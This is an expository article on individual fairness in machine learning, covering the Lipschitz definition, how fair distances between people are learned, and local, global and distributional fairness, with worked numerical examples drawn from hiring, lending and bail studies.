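# Distributional individual fairness and convex approximations of fairness constraints in training losses

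## Individual fairness and the tools needed to state it

Individual fairness means that when a system makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, those who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision should get similar outcomes. Social scientists had been testing employers for this for decades when computer scientists put the idea into mathematical form in 2011. Later researchers have looked for weaker versions that a model can learn to satisfy and an auditor can check.

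The best-known of those tests ran from July 2001 to May 2002. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with close to 5,000 invented résumés. They used first names that, according to Massachusetts birth records, were much more common among either White or African-American babies. With 2,435 résumés in each group, those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, so White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, only the name can explain the gap.

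Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each pair and a white-sounding name on the other. At 88% of the ads both sets of applicants fared equally, mainly because nobody got a call. Applicants with white-sounding names did better at 8.4% of the ads, and those with African-American-sounding names did better at 3.5%. Unequal treatment ran in both directions, so the headline gap is a net difference. Two acknowledged limits are that the experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers, and that some employers may not have noticed the name or inferred a race from it. The finding has held up. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage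 points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises more than 140 studies in 30 countries and describes racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring as widespread and little changed over time.

### The definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea into an inequality with two ingredients. One is the score, f(x), the number a model gives to a person described by features x, such as the predicted probability of repaying a loan. The other is the fair distance, d(x, y), a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, which ignores differences such as gender or race. A model is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

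|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

The constant L is the largest difference in score allowed per unit of fair distance. The original definition has no L, which is equivalent to setting L = 1; later papers, including *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), state it explicitly. Mathematicians call the inequality a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply a function may rise or fall. With L = 1, two applicants at fair distance 0.10 may have scores of 0.70 and 0.62 but not 0.70 and 0.55. At fair distance zero, the scores must be equal. The résumé experiment tests this case. If the fair distance ignores names, two résumés that are identical except for the names Emily and Lakisha are at distance zero, so any difference in their chances of a callback violates the condition.

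A model that gives everybody a score of 0.5 satisfies the inequality but is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest loss for the decision-maker among those that satisfy it. Their approach also depends heavily on the fair distance, which they expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose in public. This distance is still "notoriously hard" to learn from data, according to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026).

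### Fair to groups, unfair to people

Group fairness compares averages between groups, regardless of which individuals are similar. Its most common form, demographic parity, requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate or, for scores, that the groups' average scores are equal. Group fairness requires only a record of who belongs to which group, not a fair distance. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give this as a reason why group fairness is more common in practice than individual fairness.

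A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose there are eight loan applicants, four in each of two groups, and each has either a strong or a weak repayment record. Let the fair distance be 0 between people with the same kind of record and 1 otherwise, and let L = 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong record (3 people) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Group A, weak record (1 person) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
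| Group B, strong record (1 person) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Group B, weak record (3 people) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average score, group A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average score, group B | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Model 1 achieves exact parity, but it scores the one strong applicant in group B 0.6 below the strong applicants in group A, even though the fair distance between them is zero. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious variant, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to justify rejecting the minority later. Model 2 gives equal records equal scores, but the group averages differ by 0.30. No useful model can satisfy both parity and individual fairness here. Individual fairness requires one score for all the strong applicants and one for all the weak, so the group averages are equal only if those two scores are the same, which means that everyone is rated alike.

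In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models as screeners of job applicants. They showed the models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical within each pair except for a distinctively White or distinctively Black name, and had them answer yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the difference in callback rates was 0.14 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 871 of these, and only the Black-named candidate in 904. Because the changes almost cancelled out, an auditor who looked only at the averages would have passed the model. Some of the changes may be noise, since identical requests to a language model can return different answers, as Keita and colleagues point out. Yurochkin and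 Sun's formula for the résumé experiment uses the probability that a decision changes when the name does, which includes changes in both directions, whereas a difference in callback rates measures only the net change.

### Why the definition is hard to use

The inequality applies to every conceivable pair of people. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe about a billion different people, who form more than 10¹⁷ pairs. The conceivable people also include implausible ones, such as the three-year-old billionaire seeking a small-business loan described by Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*. No sample can rule out a violation among people it does not contain. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, observe that a model may be fair to every pair in its training data and still mistreat a small group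 that the data missed. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand. Rothblum and Yona also constructed a learning task that is trivial without the fairness requirement. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method that guarantees perfect fairness can do much better on this task than guessing, though they concede that the task's fair distance is contrived. If experts have judged the similarity of only a sample of pairs, guaranteeing fairness for all the others is impossible in principle, according to Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*.

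One response is to require fairness only on average, in the observed population and in every population close to it. That needs a definition of how close two populations are.

### Distance between populations

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earthmover distance: the least average distance over which one has to move people to turn one population into the other. Suppose four applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 50 and 80 thousand dollars, and a second population has incomes of 30, 30, 60 and 100 thousand. Pairing them off in order of income means moves of 10, 0, 10 and 20 thousand, an average of 10. A worse pairing, which sends the poorest applicant to 100 thousand, the next to 30, the third down to 30 and the richest down to 60, has an average of 30. No pairing does better than 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 10 thousand dollars. (Some authors average the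 squares of the moves and take the root. That gives 12.2 here, because long moves weigh more.)

A limit on the average change still allows large changes for individuals. Every population that the four people can reach by changing their incomes by a total of 40 thousand dollars or less is within a distance of 10 thousand dollars of the first population. This includes the population in which three incomes stay the same and the richest applicant's income rises from 80 to 120 thousand dollars.

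How far a distribution moves depends on how we measure the distance between individuals. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) uses a fair distance, under which changing the name on every résumé in a pile counts as almost no movement. Wicker and colleagues instead measure how far the features themselves move.

Dwork and colleagues had already used the Wasserstein distance to show when individual fairness implies group fairness. They proved that if a model satisfies their inequality, the average scores of two groups cannot differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between the groups, measured in fair distance. In the table above, turning group A into group B means moving two of four people from a strong record to a weak one, each over a fair distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. Model 2's gap of 0.30 is within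 that limit, and a model that gave strong applicants a 1 and weak ones a 0 would have a gap of exactly 0.5. When two groups are close in fair distance, individual fairness alone therefore guarantees near-parity in their average scores, and the two ideals can conflict seriously only when the groups are far apart.

### Losses, penalties and bounds

Training adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the known outcomes, averaged over the training data. With squared error, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the person repaid (outcome 1) and 0.64 if they defaulted (outcome 0). The training program finds a small change to each parameter that would lower the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

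Nothing in such a loss concerns fairness. Developers can change that by adding a penalty term:

total = training loss + α × unfairness.

The number α is the fairness weight. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 and an unfairness of 0.30, and a second has a loss of 0.13 and an unfairness of 0.05. At α = 0.1, their totals (loss plus α times unfairness) are 0.130 and 0.135, so the first model is preferred. At α = 0.2, the totals are 0.16 and 0.14, so the second is preferred. Yurochkin and Sun train their models with a total of this form. Training with such a penalty will leave some unfairness in place wherever that improves accuracy enough. Rothblum and Yona prefer a hard limit on unfairness, of the kind a regulator might impose, and look for the most accurate model that respects it.

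Computing unfairness often means finding a maximum over a very large set. For an applicant named Ana, this could be the largest gap between her score and that of anyone within a given fair distance of her. A program can search for it by starting from Ana's features, changing them in whatever direction widens the gap, and recording the largest gap it finds. If it finds someone whose score differs from Ana's by 0.12, then 0.12 is a lower bound on the true maximum, and a longer search might raise it. An upper bound requires an argument that covers all the candidates at once, such as a proof that no gap can exceed 0.20.

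The two bounds show that the model satisfies a tolerance of 0.25 and violates a tolerance of 0.10, but we can't tell whether it satisfies 0.15 without tightening one of them. A search that finds no violation doesn't guarantee that none exists, however long it runs. A proven upper bound does, and is called a certificate. Wicker and colleagues compute both upper and lower bounds for neural networks.

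### Convexity and relaxation

Proving upper bounds is much easier when the sets and functions involved are convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips passes outside it. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as in a bowl. Training moves downhill in small steps, so it can get stuck in a hollow that isn't the lowest point. A convex function has no such hollows, so training on a convex problem can be relied on to end near the best answer.

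A convex relaxation is a simpler convex set or function that encloses or replaces a harder one. For example, a rubber band stretched around the crescent encloses all of it, plus some empty space. The largest score gap inside the band is therefore an upper bound on the largest gap in the crescent. If the largest gap inside the band is 0.20, no gap in the crescent exceeds 0.20. The bound can be too high, because the worst point may lie in the empty space, which represents no one. Wicker and colleagues apply the same reasoning with a box. The people similar to a given applicant fill a tilted ellipsoid, which is already convex, but bounding a network's scores over a box drawn around it takes far less computation.

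Functions can also be given convex approximations. Rothblum and Yona start by counting the pairs whose scores differ by more than the fair distance plus a small slack. This count is flat between jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. They replace it with the total excess over the fair distance. For example, a pair with a score gap of 0.30 and a fair distance of 0.10 contributes 0.20, while a pair within the limit contributes nothing. For linear models the total excess is convex, and any model that keeps it under a low enough cap also meets the original limit on the count. The convex set of allowed models therefore lies inside the original set, whereas a convex hull encloses the set it approximates. Bounding a worst case requires enclosing every possibility, but a training constraint can exclude some good models as long as every model it allows meets the original standard.

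## The distance that decides who counts as similar

The simplest fair distance adds up the differences between two people's features, each multiplied by a weight. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) gives sensitive features such as gender or race a weight of zero, so two people who differ only in these are at distance zero. Suppose income and weekly working hours are measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of a feature across the population) and have weights of 1 and 0.5. Two applicants who differ by 0.4 in income and 0.6 in hours are then 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 apart.

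A weight of zero on gender doesn't remove its influence, because other features correlate with it. Benussi and colleagues suggest weighting each remaining feature according to how strongly it correlates with the sensitive ones. But separate weights cannot capture combinations of features. Income and working hours, for example, may each reveal little about a person's gender but much more together.

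### Distances that ignore whole directions

The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)).

M is a matrix, a table of numbers with one row and one column for each feature. If two people differ by a in the first feature and b in the second, the quantity under the root is M₁₁a² + 2M₁₂ab + M₂₂b². M₁₁ and M₂₂ are ordinary weights, and M₁₂ adjusts the distance when people differ in both features. If M₁₂ is negative, people who differ in the same direction on both features are closer than M₁₁ and M₂₂ alone would make them. M has to be positive semi-definite, which means the quantity under the root is never negative.

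Yurochkin and colleagues choose M so that differences between people along certain directions add nothing to the distance. Working with US census data, they blank out the gender column and fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its weights give the direction in which the predicted probability of being male (or female) rises fastest. They "project out" both this direction and that of the gender column, which means they subtract the part of the difference between two people that lies along these directions and measure the length of what remains. For race, they project out only the race column and don't fit a second regression.

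Suppose the only features besides gender are income and weekly hours, and the regression's weights, scaled to length one, are 0.6 for income and 0.8 for hours. Projecting out this direction gives M₁₁ = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, M₂₂ = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and M₁₂ = −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, with zeros everywhere in gender's row and column. The distance simplifies to |0.8a − 0.6b|, where a is the difference in income and b the difference in hours. Here are four people compared with an applicant named Ana:

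| Difference from Ana | Straight-line distance | Fair distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only (coded 0 or 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Income +0.6, hours +0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Income +1, same hours | 1 | 0.8 |
| Income +0.8, hours −0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The second person, Tom, earns more than Ana and works longer hours, in exactly the proportion that the regression uses to predict gender. An individually fair model must therefore give them the same score, even if the differences are ten times as large. The method ignores all differences along the direction that predicts gender, including any that help predict whether Tom will repay a loan.

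For an attribute with several values, the regression gives one direction per value, and for a continuous attribute, a linear regression replaces it. Developers need the attribute only to learn the distance, and only for some of the people in the data. They can then train and run the model without it, which helps where privacy rules restrict use of the attribute.

### Learning from comparable examples and human judgements

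*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) offers two methods for cases where nobody has recorded the protected attribute. The first, FACE, starts from groups of examples that deserve the same treatment, such as first names in résumé screening. It finds the directions in which the members of a group differ most and projects those directions out.

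This works if the members differ mainly in irrelevant ways. If they also differ in relevant ways, FACE may project out directions that matter. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in M that includes the term 1/(q − 1), where q compares the variance in the weakest sensitive direction with the largest variance from all other causes. The term is 0.25 at q = 5 but rises to 1 at q = 2, where the bound is uninformative because the error here can never exceed 1. More data of the same kind does not reduce this term.

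The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that a pair at distance d is labelled comparable with probability 2/(1 + exp(d²)), which is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.04 at distance 2. It then finds the M that makes the recorded labels most probable, which is a convex problem. EXPLORE learns less than FACE from a large, clean group but works better with mixed groups. In a test on census data, Mukherjee and colleagues labelled two people comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income bracket, and combined the result with a gender direction from a regression. Changing "husband" to "wife" or the reverse left the prediction unchanged for 96.6% of people with this combined distance, and for 93.4% with the regression distance alone, under the same training method. However, the labels are based on recorded income,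 so any pay discrimination in the data carries over into the distance.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a human "fairness arbiter" who knows the field and has no explicit biases. An arbiter can quite easily judge whether Ana is more like Tom or a third applicant, Eva, but will struggle to give consistent numerical distances. Ilvento observes that a learned distance can safely be too short. Suppose again that scores may differ by at most the fair distance. If two people are 0.30 apart and the learned distance is 0.10, the model must keep their scores within 0.10, which is stricter than necessary. If they are 0.10 apart and the learned distance is 0.30, the model may let their scores differ by more than 0.10, which is unfair.

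Ilvento therefore constructs underestimates of the distances between people. If Tom is 0.5 away from some reference person and Eva is 0.3 away, then Tom and Eva are at least 0.2 apart. The arbiter sorts everyone by closeness to the reference person and gives numerical distances at only a few points in the ordering. For 1,000 people, the sorting takes roughly 10,000 easy comparisons, far fewer than the 499,500 pairs they form. Two people equally far from the reference person get an estimated distance of zero, however different they are, so Ilvento repeats the procedure with several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. With too few reference people, the distance remains safe but forces the model to give very different people nearly the same score.

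Real arbiters make mistakes, and the method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* tolerates them. It needs only comparisons, and it assumes that wrong answers are most likely when the two distances are close. In simulations on five data sets, a model trained with the estimated distance had a measured fairness under that distance that differed by at most 0.6% from its fairness under the true one. But the answers in these simulations came from a formula rather than from people. Answering half of all possible comparisons among 120 people, as in the synthetic data sets, takes about 840,000 answers.

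For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury to rate how likely each of 200 Florida defendants was to commit another crime within two years. The researchers learned Mahalanobis distances from the ratings for 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned distances were clearly better than straight-line distance at telling which of two defendants was more like a third, but only slightly better at predicting ratings. Distances learned from the scores of COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts, instead of human ratings reduced the share of wrong comparisons by only two to five percentage points, for example from 40% to 38%. Another problem is that the respondents were predicting crime, not judging who deserves similar treatment. They could also see the defendants'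 demographic details, and any prejudice in their predictions would become part of the distance.

Because similarity judgements are hard to collect, *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that similarity is known for only some pairs of people in a network, such as the users of a social media site. The method trains a model to treat the known similar pairs alike, uses what the model has learned to predict which other pairs are similar, adds the most likely of these along with some random pairs, and repeats. On six real networks, this improved individual fairness while keeping accuracy high. Some of the added pairs will not be similar, but by Ilvento's reasoning such errors make the requirement too strict, so they should harm accuracy more than fairness.

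### What a wrong distance does to a guarantee

Yurochkin and colleagues prove guarantees about the highest average loss in any population within the shift budget, the largest Wasserstein distance from the observed population that a guarantee covers. If the distance between people is wrong, so is that figure, and their bound on the error includes the term

K · r · D² / √γ.

D is the largest distance between any two people, and r is the largest error in a squared distance, as a share of D². K is the most that the loss can change per unit of fair distance, and γ is the shift budget, which in this paper limits the average squared distance moved. The paper uses L, δ_c and ε for K, r and γ. With K = D = 1 and r = 1%, the formula gives 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 when γ is 0.01, and 1 when γ is 0.0001. For a loss between 0 and 1, a value of 1 means there is no guarantee.

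An error in the distance matters more when the budget is smaller, because the error is then larger relative to the movement allowed. In the proof, a penalty per unit of movement replaces the budget. This penalty, the dual variable, can be as high as K/√γ, and it multiplies every error in the distance. Yurochkin and colleagues call this step crude and note that extra assumptions would give a sharper bound. Still, the other terms in the bound shrink as the training data grows, while this one shrinks only if the distance improves. Mukherjee and colleagues use FACE's error in the same formula. At q = 5, r could be 0.25, and with a budget of 0.01 the term would be 2.5. In practice nobody can calculate r, because that would require the true distance.

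An experiment by Yurochkin and colleagues shows how a distance can look better than it is. They trained a neural network to classify words such as "smart" and "anxiety" as positive or negative, then gave it first names. A name should have no sentiment, so the fair distance between any two names is zero. With ordinary training, the network rated typically white names as much more positive than typically African-American ones. The researchers then retrained it against the worst nearby population, using two distances. One projected out the directions spanned by 94 names that an expert might list. The other projected out the 50 directions in which about 11,000 baby names from New York City varied most.

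They measured the race and gender gaps on the expert's 94 names. As a check on something other than names, they compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". All gaps are differences in log-odds, averaged over ten runs:

| Distance learned from | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 95% |
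| The expert's 94 names | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 93% |
| About 11,000 baby names | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 94% |

A gap of 7.01 means that the odds of a positive rating were about 1,100 times as high for a typical white name as for a typical African-American one. Both distances nearly eliminated this gap. The expert's list did best on names, but the test used the same names that defined the distance. On the cuisine test, its gap was almost five times that of the broader list. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting" and ask for data sets that would detect it. The cuisine test compares only one pair of sentences, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

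Audits depend on the distance too. The consistency score in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of the five people most like them, and subtracts the average gap from 1. If a model approves someone and three of their five neighbours, that person's gap is 0.4. The auditor chooses the features that determine who the neighbours are. If they include gender, most of a person's neighbours may share their gender, and a model that treats men and women differently can still have a high score. A model that rejects everyone has a perfect score. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) propose ways to compare models that are all somewhat unfair. They adapt individual measures to show how the harm falls on different subgroups, while keeping the evidence of who was harmed.

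### The moral choice in the distance

Statistics alone cannot settle whether Ana and Tom are alike. Someone who blames the income gap between them on discrimination may want the lender to ignore it, while someone concerned only with whether each can afford the repayments will want it to count. The inequality can be applied equally well with either distance. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness, partly because people must make moral judgements before they have a distance to apply. Fleisher also argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness, and that distances learned from human judgements may contain the judges' implicit biases.

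Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many fields people agree about fairness more than they disagree. They aim to "encode what we agree on in a metric" to remove at least the biases that everyone recognises. This assumption is reasonable for names on résumés but weaker for bail, where people who agree about the risk can still disagree about the right treatment. Wang and colleagues also asked their respondents which defendants should get bail. On average, respondents granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they had themselves rated extremely likely to reoffend, but the figure ranged from zero to 76.5%.

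Ilvento regards disagreement between arbiters as useful, because it concerns specific people and may be easier to resolve than a dispute about principles. To detect implicit bias, Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature should matter to a judgement and, if they say no, having others judge the same case with that feature hidden or changed. Ilvento leaves it to public debate to decide who should be an arbiter and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. For small disagreements, one option is to use the shortest distance any arbiter gives for a pair, so the model has to satisfy the arbiter who sees the two people as most alike. Serious disagreements call for discussion, and where society has no shared view of who is similar, Ilvento thinks a fair procedure may be better than fairness based on outcomes.

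## Local, global and distributional fairness compared

A fair distance specifies which people count as similar, but not whom the model must treat fairly. That could be one particular applicant, everyone who could conceivably apply, or the population on average. Each choice gives a different definition of fairness, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

All three start from local unfairness, the largest gap between a person's score and that of anyone within the similarity threshold δ:

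I(x, δ) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| over all y with d(x, y) ≤ δ.

The person y can be hypothetical. If an applicant with features y would be within δ of Ana, the gap between their scores counts towards Ana's local unfairness.

### One person or every possible person

A model is locally fair to person x if

I(x, δ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If Ana's score is 0.70 and the tolerance is 0.05, everyone similar to her must score between 0.65 and 0.75. Software can now prove such statements one person at a time. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a tool for checking neural networks, reports tests on US census data in which only the sensitive attribute could change. The tool proved fairness for 87% to 89% of the people tested, in under a second each on average. The share fell as the other features were allowed to vary more.

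A model is globally fair if I(x, δ) ≤ ε for every possible input x, including inputs unlike any past applicant. Benussi and colleagues seek this guarantee for neural networks. Global fairness is close to the inequality of Dwork and colleagues, but it applies at only one distance, δ. A score that jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at some point violates their inequality for every constant L, because people just either side of the jump are almost identical. The same score is globally fair with a tolerance of ε = 0.6. It follows from a result in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) that the inequality holds with constant L exactly when I(x, δ) ≤ Lδ for every person and every threshold δ.

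Local fairness to the people in a data set doesn't imply global fairness. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) describes four cases in which a verifier found violations far from the training data but none near it. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) argues that checks around particular inputs are not enough to certify individual fairness, which concerns any two people who differ only in protected attributes, anywhere in the input space.

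Wicker and colleagues doubt that all such violations matter. A model that treats every real loan applicant well still fails global fairness if its outputs differ too much between their hypothetical three-year-old billionaire and a similar applicant. Ruling out all such cases also takes a lot of computation. They note that training a network of only 32 hidden units to be globally fair can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. But an input far from the training data may describe a real person from a group that the data missed.

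### Every nearby population

Distributional individual fairness, as Wicker and colleagues define it, replaces the single person with an average and the set of all possible people with a set of populations:

the largest average of I(x, δ) in any population P with W(P, P₀) ≤ γ must be at most ε.

P₀ is the observed population, W is the Wasserstein distance, and γ is the shift budget, which limits how far the whole population may move. The threshold δ limits how far each person may be from the people they are compared with.

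With γ = 0, the definition measures only the average local unfairness of the observed population. As γ grows, more of the population can shift to wherever the model is least fair, and the value rises towards the global one. It cannot exceed the global value, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

The definition covers applicants like the billionaire but gives them little weight. Suppose the billionaire is 50 units from the nearest observed person and the budget is 0.1. Such applicants can then make up at most 0.1/50 = 0.2% of any population within the budget. Since no two scores differ by more than 1, they add at most 0.002 to the average. Applicants of an unseen type only 0.5 units from the observed people could make up as much as 20%.

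### Four applicants

Four applicants stand at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and distance along the line is both the fair distance and the measure of movement. The score is 0.2 up to position 2.4, rises steadily to 0.8 at 2.6 and stays there. The threshold δ is 0.5 and the budget γ is 0.1.

The applicants at 0 and 1 have zero local unfairness because everyone within 0.5 of them has a score of 0.2. The applicants at 2 and 3 have scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and both are similar to someone at 2.5 with a score of 0.5, so each has a local unfairness of 0.3. The average is (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.15.

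The global value is 0.6. A person at 2.1 has a score of 0.2 and is within 0.5 of someone at 2.6 with a score of 0.8. No gap can be larger, because all scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

The worst nearby population is usually hard to calculate, but here it can be found by hand. Let each applicant stand for 250 people, so that a budget of 0.1 per person allows 100 units of movement in total. Moving the 250 people at 2 to 2.1 uses 25 units and doubles their local unfairness to 0.6. Moving those at 3 to 2.9 uses another 25 and has the same effect. The people at 1 would each have to move 1.1 units to reach 2.1, so the remaining 50 units are enough for about 45 of them. About 545 of the 1,000 people now have a local unfairness of 0.6, and the average is 0.327.

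No other use of the budget produces more unfairness, because each unit used on the people at 2 and 3 adds 3 to the total, compared with 0.55 for the people at 1 and 0.29 for those at 0. If the budget instead limited the average squared distance to 0.1² = 0.01, long moves would use more of the budget and the value would be only 0.302.

The figure of 0.327 depends on splitting the 250 people at 1, which the definition allows. The formula Wicker and colleagues use to calculate their bounds moves each observed person as a whole, so the last 50 units have no effect and the value is 0.300. This matters less in larger data sets. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) studies the highest average loss in any nearby population. It shows that splitting each of N people into K parts that can move separately leaves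 an error of at most a constant divided by N × K.

The definitions give different results for a second score. This score is 0.2 everywhere below 3.2 and 0.8 at 3.2 and above, so only the applicant at 3 is similar to anyone with a different score.

| | Score rises between 2.4 and 2.6 | Score jumps at 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local unfairness of the four applicants | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Average local unfairness | 0.15 | 0.15 |
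| Distributional value, γ = 0.1 | 0.327 | 0.236 |
| Global value | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the first score is locally fair to all four applicants but not distributionally fair, because possible applicants close to them, such as one at 2.1, face a gap of 0.6. The second score is distributionally fair, even though the applicant at 3 faces a gap of twice the tolerance. Distributional fairness is stricter than local fairness to the observed applicants in that it also covers people who are not in the data, but more lenient in that small gaps for most people can offset a large gap for one.

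Neither score is globally fair at this tolerance. For a linear score, all the values would be equal, because the score changes at the same rate everywhere, so nobody can move to a steeper part.

### Two earlier definitions

Wicker and colleagues credit the idea of distributional individual fairness to Yurochkin and colleagues, whose own definition, "distributionally robust fairness", measures something else. It requires a model's average loss to stay below a limit in every population within the budget, where people's features may change but their recorded outcomes stay the same. Because the loss depends on those outcomes, the definition requires accuracy as well as fairness, as Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge.

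The example of the four applicants shows how the two can conflict. Suppose the applicant at 3 repaid a loan and the others defaulted. The first score in the table has a squared error of 0.04 for each of them. If the average squared distance moved is limited to 0.01, the worst population has about 2.8% of people shifted across the rise, where their squared error is 0.64, and the average loss reaches 0.057. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.25, the share who repaid, has an average loss of 0.188 however far they move. The unfair model therefore meets a loss limit of 0.1, while the perfectly fair one does not.

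Later in the same paper, Yurochkin and colleagues call a model individually fair if its worst-case loss is only slightly higher than its ordinary loss. By this measure the constant score does better, with a difference of 0 compared with 0.017. But equal losses don't guarantee equal treatment. A model that predicts occupations might give two surgeons, a man and a woman, the same probability of being a surgeon, but rank "professor" as the next most likely job for him and "nurse" for her. A common loss that depends only on the probability of the correct answer would be the same for both.

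Yurochkin and Sun avoid this by comparing the scores themselves. Their definition, the first of the two to use the name "distributional individual fairness", assigns each person x in the population a comparison partner y. It requires that

the average of |f(x) − f(y)| be at most ε for every choice of partners whose average distance d(x, y) from the people they are paired with is at most δ.

(The paper swaps the two letters.) The population stays fixed, and only the partners vary. A partner may be far away if others are close enough to keep the average distance within the limit.

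For the first score and an average partner distance of 0.5, the four applicants have 2 units of distance to share. Pairing the applicant at 2 with a partner at 2.6 uses 0.6 units and produces a gap of 0.6, as does pairing the applicant at 3 with a partner at 2.4. That leaves 0.8 units, which is half the distance from 1 to 2.6. Because the definition allows random partners, the applicant at 1 can have a partner at 2.6 half the time and an identical partner otherwise, for an average gap of 0.3. The four gaps of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 average 0.375. If every partner had to be within 0.5, the average would be 0.15.

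This is why Yurochkin and Sun describe their definition as "more stringent in some ways" than the original, although it only limits an average. Some of the extra strictness is hard to justify as fairness. The applicant at 1 and the partner at 2.6 are more than three times as far apart as the similarity threshold in the other definitions, so a gap between their scores may be appropriate. Wicker and colleagues let the population move but compare each person only with people within a distance of δ.

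*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) calls this definition "an established relaxation" of individual fairness, but its formula also requires the partners, taken together, to have the same distribution as the population. In the example, the partners must then be the four applicants. The worst choice pairs the applicants at 2 and 3 with each other, which gives 0.30 instead of 0.375. A test that applies this formula to a data set would never consider a person outside the data set.

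Other authors use similar names for different ideas:

- Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, assign people to clusters at random and require similar people to have similar probabilities of ending up in each one.
- Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, average over the many decisions that one person faces, such as applications to several schools, and ask that everyone have about the same error rate.
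- The "Wasserstein distributional fairness" of *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) concerns group fairness in the worst nearby population.

### What the average gains and what it hides

The distributional definition covers some unobserved people without giving every conceivable person equal importance. Covering them matters for the first score, because an auditor who checked only the four applicants would find no gap above 0.3 and would miss the gap of 0.6 that a new applicant at 2.1 would face.

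However, populations can be close to the observed one without being realistic. Taturyan and colleagues raise this objection to sets based on another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each kind of person is in two populations. If a group makes up half the training data and a developer wants to cover any share from 10% to 90%, the set needs a radius of at least 0.37. A set that large also contains populations in which the features and outcomes within each group are drastically different. Taturyan and colleagues therefore vary only the groups' shares. A Wasserstein budget limits how far people move, but the worst population in the example still puts over half of all applicants at 2.1 and 2.9, whether or not this could occur.

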